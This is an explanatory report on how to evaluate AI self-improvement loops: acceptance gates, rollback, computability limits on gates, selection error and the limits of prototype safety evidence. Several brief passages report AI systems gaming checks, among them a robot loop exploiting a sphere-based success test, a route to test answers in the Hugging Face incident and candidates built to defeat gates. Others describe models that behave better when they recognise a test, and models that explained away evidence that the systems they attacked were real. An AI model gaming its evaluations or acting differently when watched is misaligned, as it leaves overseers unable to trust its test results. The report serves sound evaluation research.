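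In separate runs, Ma and Wu let each gate's decisions affect what the robot learned next:

| Rule, with 2,000 trials per decision | Updates adopted | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Conservative gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Less conservative gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| Always adopt an update trained only on the new task | 100% | 28.1% |
| Always adopt an update trained on new and old tasks | 100% | 100% |

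The last method, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training. It worked better than either gate because it never made the robot worse at an old task, so it didn't need a gate. Training only on the new task made the robot forget most of what it had learned. The experiment was deliberately simple, with one action per attempt and enough storage for all the old examples, so replay may not work as well on a real robot.

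Other robot studies show a benefit from gating. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an agent that revised the harness of a simulated robot. Accepting every revision made the harness worse within a few rounds, but keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised held-out success from 51% to 67%. A gate therefore helps most when the agent often proposes harmful changes. Ma and Wu recommend reporting how many useful updates a gate misses as well as how many bad ones it admits. In their runs, the less conservative gate missed 60.4% of the opportunities to adopt a useful update.

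### Allowing only changes that the system can undo

A developer can use a less strict gate if mistakes are easy to undo. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that an agent should keep a change to its harness only after showing that it can reverse the change.

Each proposal includes the change, a program that records what the change will overwrite, and a program that uses this record to restore the earlier state. For example, if an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new configuration contains only the 60, so the agent must save the old value before making the change. If no timeout existed before, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

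EvoUndo tests the change and its reversal on 10 versions of the harness and uses any failures to guide repairs. It then tries 40 other versions, half of them with structural differences such as unfamiliar settings or conflicting connections. The reversal must work on at least 19 of the 20 versions in each half. The agent also declares which parts of the harness it will affect. EvoUndo compares this list with the changes it observes, so an agent cannot pass by leaving an effect off the list.

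Language models improved the harness in 478 of 600 tasks, but 197 of these changes, or 41%, failed the recovery test. The model repaired none of the failures with ordinary feedback and 38 with more precise feedback. The main obstacle was that the recovery programs could restore only settings, prompts, tools and routing. When Sah and colleagues added operations for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, the model repaired 180 of the 197, even with ordinary feedback.

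Stricter testing again involved a tradeoff. On 300 new tasks, increasing the number of harness versions used for feedback from 2 to 20 reduced the rate of false passes from 16.8% to zero, but it also lowered the share of tasks with a successful repair from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A saved copy is usually the better choice when the developer can make one. Sah and colleagues tested whether they could undo one change while keeping others. When the changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring a copy of the relevant part worked in all 300 cases, while EvoUndo worked in 243. When the changes affected the same part, the copies worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. Sah and colleagues found no case in which only EvoUndo succeeded. Developers of a small prototype can therefore rely on saved copies, but they should still test recovery from more than one starting state.

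### What rollback cannot reach

Rollback can restore only data that the operator stores and controls. It cannot make a customer forget a private message or recover a payment that someone has already spent.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes three forms of rollback: restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback, and fewer still can reverse outside effects.

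Some actions are reversible only if the tool prepares for it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, gives the example of deleting a database. The delete command isn't enough to rebuild the database, so the tool has to save the database's structure and contents first. An email sent to an outside address can't be undone even with preparation. CoAgent therefore blocks an irreversible action until the agents ahead of it have committed their work and can no longer force the action to be undone.

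A prototype can avoid much of this problem by letting the agent propose irreversible actions without carrying them out. *MMLA* assigns the decision to a separate executor. In an airline prototype, for instance, the agent could draft a refund for the operator to compare with the correct one, without any money moving.

Robots have to act in order to learn, so their developers cannot always test a proposed change without physical consequences. If a robot crushes an object, an operator can restore the previous control program but cannot undo the damage. If the robot also damaged its gripper, the old program may no longer work, because it was designed for an undamaged one. Even on intact hardware, the old program may be incompatible with a newer memory format or model, so the operator should restore matching versions of all three together. Developers have to set limits on force, movement and the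 number of trials before the robot first moves.

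## What a bounded test can prove about an update

Even if nobody can tamper with a gate, it can still accept a bad update or reject a good one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and four colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence prove that no automatic gate can avoid both mistakes for every possible update. A gate can avoid both if it considers only a finite list of updates and its test is short enough to run in full, but then it is right only about the result of that test.

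The proofs come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can always answer. They rely mainly on the fact that one program can run another.

### True scores, sound gates and complete gates

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a computer program. Its true score measures what the designers care about and can depend on anything the program might ever do, so there may be no way to compute it. For example, a program that is still running after an hour might finish in the next minute or never.

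The gate is also a program, and it always finishes. It receives the current agent and a candidate, then accepts or rejects the candidate. A candidate is an improvement if its true score is higher than the current agent's.

A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements (in Wang and Qi's terms, it makes no false admissions) and complete if it accepts every improvement (it makes no false rejections). Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

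### Why no gate can be both

The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if, on input 0, it eventually finishes and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0, so it scores 0, and any candidate that scores 1 is an improvement.

Suppose that someone claims to have a sound and complete gate. A programmer can use that gate to write a candidate with these instructions:

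1. Run the gate on the current agent and on this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The first step requires the candidate to work with its own code. This is possible because a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a program can use its own code in any computation. Quines, which are short programs that print their own source code, are a simple example. The candidate always finishes because the gate does.

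The gate can give only two verdicts:

| Verdict | Candidate's output | Candidate's true score | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepted a candidate that is no better, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

Either verdict would be wrong, so the gate cannot be both sound and complete. The candidate works out the verdict in advance by running a copy of the gate, rather than waiting for the real verdict and then changing its behaviour.

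Adding a special rule to catch this candidate would not solve the problem, because the programmer could follow the same recipe to write a new candidate that defeats the revised gate.

The proof also works for more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs must score higher than others.

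Moser and colleagues say that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being better than the current agent is one such property. The newer proof adds a method for constructing a candidate that defeats any given gate, which also leads to further results.

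### Searching a list, tossing coins and hiding the gate

A self-improvement loop could make progress without judging every possible update if it had a search program that found one improvement whenever the list of proposals contained one. No search program can always do this without mistakes either, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals.

In this proof, the list contains one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The special candidate runs the search program and outputs 0 if the search would choose it, or 1 if it would not. If the search chooses the special candidate, that candidate is no better than the current agent. If it doesn't, the special candidate is an improvement, and the search has either chosen a copy or wrongly reported that the list contains no improvement.

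Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and only has to be right with probability at least two thirds. Because it always finishes, it can toss only a finite number of coins for each candidate. Another program could try every sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If that program accepted whenever the probability was at least one half, it would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

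Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past verdicts, much as Anthropic's April agents worked out correct labels from their scores.

The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, so they do not rule out that human review helps. But this is not evidence that reviewers make fewer mistakes.

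### What a finite test restores

The guarantees hold again if the designer limits how many proposals to consider, how long the proposer may take to generate each one, and how long each program may run in the test. A program's bounded score is the score it earns within the test's time limit. The gate can now run every proposal, compare its bounded score with the current agent's, and return the first that does better.

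Suppose a search allows one minute to generate each of 20 proposals and one minute to test each program. The search takes at most 41 minutes: 20 to generate the proposals, 20 to test them and 1 to test the current agent. If any proposal that arrives in time has a higher bounded score than the current agent, the search will find one.

The candidate from the earlier proofs is no longer a problem. It would have to run the whole search, including a one-minute test of itself, within its own one-minute limit. It runs out of time and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

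*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also avoids Rice's theorem by judging only what a system does within a limited simulation. In both papers, the guarantee covers only behaviour within the limit, so a program with a higher bounded score might still fail on the next task or on the same task reworded.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a program checked that a gate followed five rules on all 72 inputs it could receive. This shows that the gate applies its rules correctly, but whether it accepts good changes still depends on the tests that supply those inputs.

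For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, the proof requires a limit on the number of steps, a finite set of possible actions and observations, and a gate that can calculate the exact probability of each observation. A board game could meet these conditions, but conversations with an airline's customers could not, because nobody knows the exact probability of each thing a customer might say.

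The basic proof also assumes that a program gives the same output every time. A language-model agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a few runs only estimate its bounded score. A statistical rule can limit but not eliminate the risk of a mistake. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that limits the chance that a loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement, provided that the score and the source of test cases stay fixed and the loop cannot rewrite the gate.

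### How the true score can fall while the test score rises

A gate can be right about the test every time and still make the agent worse. As a toy example, imagine an agent that has to handle 100 cases, only 10 of which are in the test. At first it passes 5 of the tested cases and 75 of the others. Each update gains one tested case and loses three untested ones:

| Updates accepted | Tested cases passed (of 10) | Untested cases passed (of 90) | Total (of 100) |
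|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| 1 | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| 2 | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| 3 | 8 | 66 | 74 |
| 4 | 9 | 63 | 72 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The gate correctly detects that every update raises the bounded score. After five updates, the agent has a perfect test result, but its success rate on untested cases has fallen from 83% to 67%.

Moser and colleagues use an example to prove that this kind of drift is possible. The losses in it lie beyond the test's time limit, not in untested cases. The original agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any within the limit, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough to pass one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the bounded score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5.

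No program in this example runs the gate or tries to exploit it, so the limits that defeat the self-referential candidate don't prevent drift.

Drift is more likely when tested and untested abilities compete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a system that can move resources from unscored things to scored ones. If optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored thing ends up at its lowest possible level. Many updates involve no such competition. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench carried over to Polyglot.

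The loss would show up with a longer time limit in the ten-task example and with a wider set of cases in the toy example. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the regular test small for speed and occasionally running a larger one. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of larger tests.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results show that every automatic gate fails on at least one candidate, but not that a real loop will ever propose that candidate. They are consistent with a gate that is wrong only about strange self-referential programs, and also with one that is wrong about half of ordinary code changes.

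Developers have to measure how often their acceptance gates fail. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found that an average of 45.59% of the updates accepted by a simple keep-if-higher gate were inferior, compared with 2.78% for their statistical gate. They tested two language models on three benchmarks, and the rates could be very different in another self-improvement loop.

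The theorems also allow someone to prove that a particular program is correct. Google's experts did this when they confirmed that AlphaEvolve's attention code worked for all possible inputs. A gate could require every update to come with a proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine. Such a gate is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. With their simple score, proving an improvement means proving that the current agent scores 0, which may require proving that the agent will never finish.

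Another option is to restrict the changes so that some failures are impossible. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, for example, could never make a multiplication incorrect.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies a similar idea to model weights. Suppose a model's behaviour can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in its weights, and its current behaviour is a distance *m* from anything unsafe. Any update smaller than *m*/*L* is then safe. In a trial on GPT-2, a small and old language model, a gate based on this rule accepted 35% of safe updates and no unsafe ones, provided the estimate of *L* was correct. The gate checks only for safety, so a self-improvement loop would still need a separate test of whether an update improves the model.

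A gate that only estimates whether an update is safe faces a severe tradeoff over many rounds between blocking unsafe updates and accepting safe ones. In one of Scrivens' calculations, measurements of safe and unsafe updates follow two overlapping bell curves, one standard deviation apart. The gate makes a million decisions and can accept only one unsafe update on average over the whole run, even if every proposal is unsafe. A gate that strict would accept only about 87 updates even if every proposal were safe, while a gate that could prove half of the safe updates safe would accept 500,000. The size of the gap depends on how much the curves overlap, but a developer who plans a very long run should not expect a fallible test to be both very safe and very permissive.

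### Designing the test around its limits

The designer of a prototype should first write down exactly what the test can establish. A finite test can settle a claim such as "Version 7 solved more of these 200 tasks than version 6, with ten minutes per task" if the results don't vary between runs. The broader claim that version 7 is a better programmer also depends on tasks and conditions outside the test.

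The designer also has to choose whether to risk accepting bad updates or rejecting good ones. Inside a sealed prototype with stored versions, the designer can favor completeness (accepting all good updates), because a bad update is easy to discard. Soundness (accepting only good updates) matters more when deciding whether to promote an update beyond the prototype.

Some kinds of drift are easy to look for. The prototype can record which tasks each version lost, as well as how many it gained. The designer can also occasionally let a candidate finish after it runs out of time, to see whether the update has replaced slow correct answers with fast answers to fewer tasks.

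As in Lonkar's rule, the larger test should compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the original agent, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed. It should also remain held out, with a stopping rule set in advance.

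## What prototype results show about production

A larger held-out test still runs under the prototype's conditions. Production may involve different data, larger models, more rounds, wider permissions and a more capable proposer. The gate may also match the developer's real aim less closely, and a model may behave differently if it can distinguish a test from real work.

Several of these conditions changed at once when Anthropic tried one of its April methods on Claude Sonnet 4. A developer can learn more by changing one condition at a time and remeasuring the gain after each change.

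### Data, the gate and the number of rounds

Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on recent data from the data centres that would use it, and the gain carried over. Other loops have kept much less of their gain on new data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, a loop for coding agents that raised a harness's accuracy on its 60 search tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The same harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks outside the search. In another experiment they cite, the version that scored highest on the search tasks did about as well as the original harness on unfamiliar tasks.

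To narrow the gap between prototype and production, a developer can test a change on newer records from the same source, then on records from a second source that the loop never used. If the gain disappears on the newer records, the work may be changing. If it disappears only on the second source, the loop has probably adapted to peculiarities of the first.

New data cannot correct a gate that measures the wrong thing. One robotics loop accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task it was meant to learn. The gate counted a reach as successful if it ended anywhere within a sphere, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

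After the search, a trusted reference, such as an expert or an exact program, should grade a sample of the changes that the gate accepted.

Drift can take more rounds to appear than a prototype runs. In ECG-RSI, a loop that revises how it produces training data, the error rate on the loop's own feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. But the average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores on three of them fell. Developers can check for late drift by continuing a few prototype runs well past the planned number of rounds, with outside tests at points fixed in advance.

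### Permissions and a more capable proposer

Wang and Qi tested prompt edits on a benchmark with a mock airline database, but the agents on Uniphore's platform write to live business systems. Tests on a mock database can show that an agent cancels the wrong booking, but not what happens when other systems respond to the cancellation by issuing a refund or selling the seat.

More permissions can also give a system new ways to raise its score. In the Hugging Face incident, a connection meant for installing software provided part of a route to the test answers. A developer can first have the system propose actions on copies of live requests, then grant permissions one at a time, starting with those for actions that are easy to undo.

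The proposer is likely to change too, because a developer may test a loop with a cheap model and run it in production with a better one. The result can depend heavily on the model. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the Self-Taught Optimizer's self-improved procedure helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model.

A stronger proposer may also find flaws in the gate that a weaker one missed. A developer can test this by replacing only the proposer and counting how many changes the gate accepts but a trusted reference rejects. If the proxy score rises faster than before but the held-out score does not, the gate is probably too weak for the new proposer.

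### From a five-minute training run to a larger model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. It is a simpler example than Anthropic's two studies.

The agent can edit one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model and its training program. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if the model then predicts validation text more accurately. A second file prepares the data and never changes. A person guides the research through instructions in a third file.

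Garry's List reproduces a progress chart with 83 experiments, of which the loop kept 15. One kept change halved the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, so it could make more updates in five minutes. Others adjusted learning rates or shortened the stretch of text that some layers use.

Some of these changes may suit only a short run. A model that trains for weeks has time for many updates anyway, so it may gain nothing from smaller batches. Hardware also matters because a faster processor can do more training in the same five minutes. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, the best configuration will differ between machines, and scores from different machines are not directly comparable.

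Karpathy then reported in a post that about 20 changes found on a 12-layer model also helped a 24-layer one. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that changes found in small training runs can work at a somewhat larger scale, but it comes from one project and one person's measurements, and the larger model was still tiny by production standards.

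Testing a method on models of several sizes shows the developer whether the gain shrinks as models grow, which testing at one size can't. Suppose a method adds 8 points to a model with 1 billion parameters, 4 points at 4 billion and 2 points at 16 billion. If the gain kept halving with every fourfold increase in size, it would be about a quarter of a point at 1 trillion. The trend might not continue, but the developer would know not to expect 8 points from the largest model.

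### Why the best result is usually too good

Garry's List says of the autoresearch chart, "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded." One short run of each change is not enough to show this, because some of the kept changes may have scored well by chance.

Selection error is the amount by which a score is too high because someone chose it for being high. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes that have no effect. Each version attempts 100 independent tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of a version's score is

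√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The best change will therefore seem to solve about 59% of tasks, a gain of 9 points from nothing but luck.

The false gain grows with the number of changes and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Useless changes tested | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each | 1,600 tasks each |
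|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

The winner's expected score returns to 50% on a fresh held-out test. The measured score could easily be 45% or 55% with only 100 new tasks, but its standard deviation falls to 1.25 points with 1,600.

Researchers have seen the same effect in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a project called Athanor, which re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. Without selection error, this would have happened for only about half of them.

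A held-out test corrects the winner's score, but the loop may still have chosen the wrong change. Suppose one of the 20 changes raises the true success rate to 55%. It will have the highest score only about 23% of the time, because one of the 19 useless changes will usually score higher by chance. The developer might then see no gain on the held-out test and conclude that the search had found nothing. Testing the best five changes on fresh tasks makes it more likely that the developer finds the useful one, but the final score then has to come from a third set of tasks.

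### What a clean safety record can show

If a system breaks out of its sandbox once, the developer knows that it can do so under those conditions. A run without a break-out is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the system might break out on the next attempt.

If a prototype completes 300 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A system with that rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 production runs. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*, so a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that failures occur in no more than 1 in 10,000. This is a reason to rely on barriers as well as tests of behaviour when even one failure could be serious.

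The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 situations, each repeated 10 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given situation, the repetitions add no information, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

One failure is weak evidence of how common such failures are. If a system fails once in 300 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.8%. The failure may also be more or less likely in production than in an artificial test. But it gives the developer a specific fault to investigate, whereas the developer can't tell from a test with no failures which untested situation might cause trouble.

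### When a model can tell that it is in a test

These limits apply to production only if production resembles the test. A developer can copy the tasks, tools and data closely and still leave clues that the situation is artificial, such as fictional company names. If the model behaves better when it detects these clues, the test will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs that it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of them. 300 independent tests then have a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of showing no misbehaviour. From that result, the developer would calculate an upper limit of 1% on the rate of misbehaviour, but the model would misbehave about 500 times in 10,000 production runs.

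A model can also mistake real systems for a test. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models may have explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A model that is reckless only when it thinks nothing is at stake can still do damage if a gap in the prototype's boundary lets it reach real systems.

A developer can look for both problems by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in clues about whether they are tests. Both tasks would run in the same sealed environment, but one might involve a fictional company and the other a realistic one. A difference in behaviour would show that the clues matter. Similar behaviour would be reassuring, though the model might have identified both tasks as tests. The model's written reasoning can show that it identified a task as a possible test, but the absence of such remarks doesn't prove that it didn't.

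The developer can also build test tasks from production records, after removing private data. Once the system is live, reviewers can check whether it behaves as it did in the tests.

### How often researchers test the loop itself

In an audit, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often published studies provide the evidence their claims need. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers had run an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. The main analysis covers the 90 that described their own system as recursively self-improving.

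The audit recorded 30 items for each study, such as what the loop changed, who graded the result and how many times the whole loop ran. An AI assistant read the papers and proposed the first codes. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them.

The assistant's codes were therefore much less reliable than the person's. Chen, Zhu and Zheng clarified the rules and recoded the items most affected, but nobody checked most of the other papers individually. The human-checked sample, from which they later dropped one study, is small but more trustworthy:

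| Evidence reported | 90 main studies | Human-checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| A test of the final system that goes at least partly beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% | 41% |
| Outside tests of versions from several rounds | 43% | 45% |
| A comparison with another method at the same budget | 37% | 34% |
| Outside tests of at least two full runs of the loop | 22% | 14% |
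| A control with useless or shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |

(The sample includes some studies that mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation.)

In the main group, 81 of the 90 studies tested the product at least partly on tasks that weren't used to develop it, but only 20 tested the results of two or more runs. Readers of most of these papers therefore cannot tell whether another run would succeed. Repeating a loop can be expensive, especially if each run trains a model.

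MetaRSI is one of the few studies that ran a swap test of its proposer at a matched budget. The original and updated proposers each started from a copy of the same system. The updated proposer added 7.2 points, and the original added 4.9. Researchers would learn more about recursive improvement from more studies of this kind than from more examples of a rising final score.

In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported that their gains carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. This is not a failure rate, because most studies do not publish both sets of scores needed to reveal such a gap. The audit also covers only what papers report, so it misses any tests that researchers ran but left out. The search relied on a phrase, so it missed similar systems that use other names.

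The audit also compared the scope each paper's introduction suggested with the scope its experiments covered. In 30% of all the studies, and 55% of the studies that humans checked, the introduction suggested a wider scope than the experiments covered.

### A claim kept to its evidence

The claims in *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) stay closer to the evidence. *Regimes* describes an improvement loop for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The agent often has the right passage in its context and still gives the wrong answer. The loop sorts these failures by cause, and a language model then edits the part of the agent where a change could fix the most common kind.

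A change must pass a code check and a sandbox trial. It must then reduce the targeted kind of failure without lowering overall accuracy on the questions used in the search, and it must do no worse on a separate set of questions. A log records each diagnosis, test and decision so another person can replay the run.

Nakajima repeated the experiment on five random splits of the same 500 questions. Accuracy on the separate questions rose by 5 to 10 points in four splits and by 1 point in the fifth. In one run, a gain of 18 points on the search questions shrank to 4 on the separate questions, which showed selection error and overfitting.

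The paper makes correspondingly narrow claims. Nakajima says that only two of the five gains were statistically significant on their own, and that the significance calculation for one of them did not account for four successive promotions in the run. The five splits share one pool of questions, so he treats their combined result as descriptive and not as independent confirmation. He also connected the loop to a second task, writing database queries, but claims only that it can run there.

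He also does not claim that sorting failures by cause made the loop work. A model that saw the failed examples without labels might have done just as well, and he names this as the main open question.

The gate could be stricter. It accepted any change that scored at least as well as the current version on the separate questions, so a useless change would pass at least half the time. The reported gains also appear to come from those same questions, which would inflate the results somewhat. Nakajima recommends a higher threshold and a rule for stopping when progress levels off. The evidence supports a modest gain on one benchmark with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and he claims little more than that.

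### Measuring the effect in production

No prototype can measure how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this directly at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

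METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

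That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, says the estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, but may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further.

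METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, this implies that Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI, so the 80% estimate depends on judgement. In a prototype, researchers can run the loop with and without the feature they want to test.

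Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. Both figures could be right if individual work gets faster but other steps, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, do not. People may also overestimate the benefit. In a separate May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work.

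Controlled experiments in real workplaces can be difficult too. In February, METR (2026) said its study of software developers no longer gave a reliable estimate of how much AI sped them up. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

Outsiders also have little opportunity to check the Anthropic result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make the work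 harder to check but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster.

Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models, and that its team disagreed about some of the findings. Such an outside assessment is still better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but other groups cannot reproduce it.

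METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A prototype test of one loop would not have settled either question, because both depend on how Anthropic uses its models across the company.

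Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone, so the assessment does not show that closed improvement loops work in production. The overall figure also does not show which methods from small experiments succeeded at full scale. To find that out, Anthropic would have to track individual changes from prototype to production and publish both the failures and the successes.

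The following table shows how far a well-run prototype can support different claims:

| Claim | Support from a prototype | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better at the tested kind of task | Can support | A fresh held-out test and an independent grader |
| The loop can produce the gain again | Can support | Several full runs from the same starting point |
| A particular failure is possible | Can support | One well-documented failure, with the conditions that produced it |
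| The gain will hold on newer data or a somewhat larger model | Supports weakly | Tests on later records and at several model sizes |
| A failure will be rare in production | Supports weakly | Many independent runs that closely resemble production |
| The loop will keep improving over many more rounds | Supports weakly | Longer runs with outside tests at fixed points |
| The same gate will work with a much more capable proposer | Does not support | A new test with that proposer |
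| A model that recognises tests will behave the same way in real work | Does not support | Tests without obvious clues, and checks after release |
| The loop will speed up a company's AI development by a given amount | Does not support | Measurement across the company, with a credible comparison |
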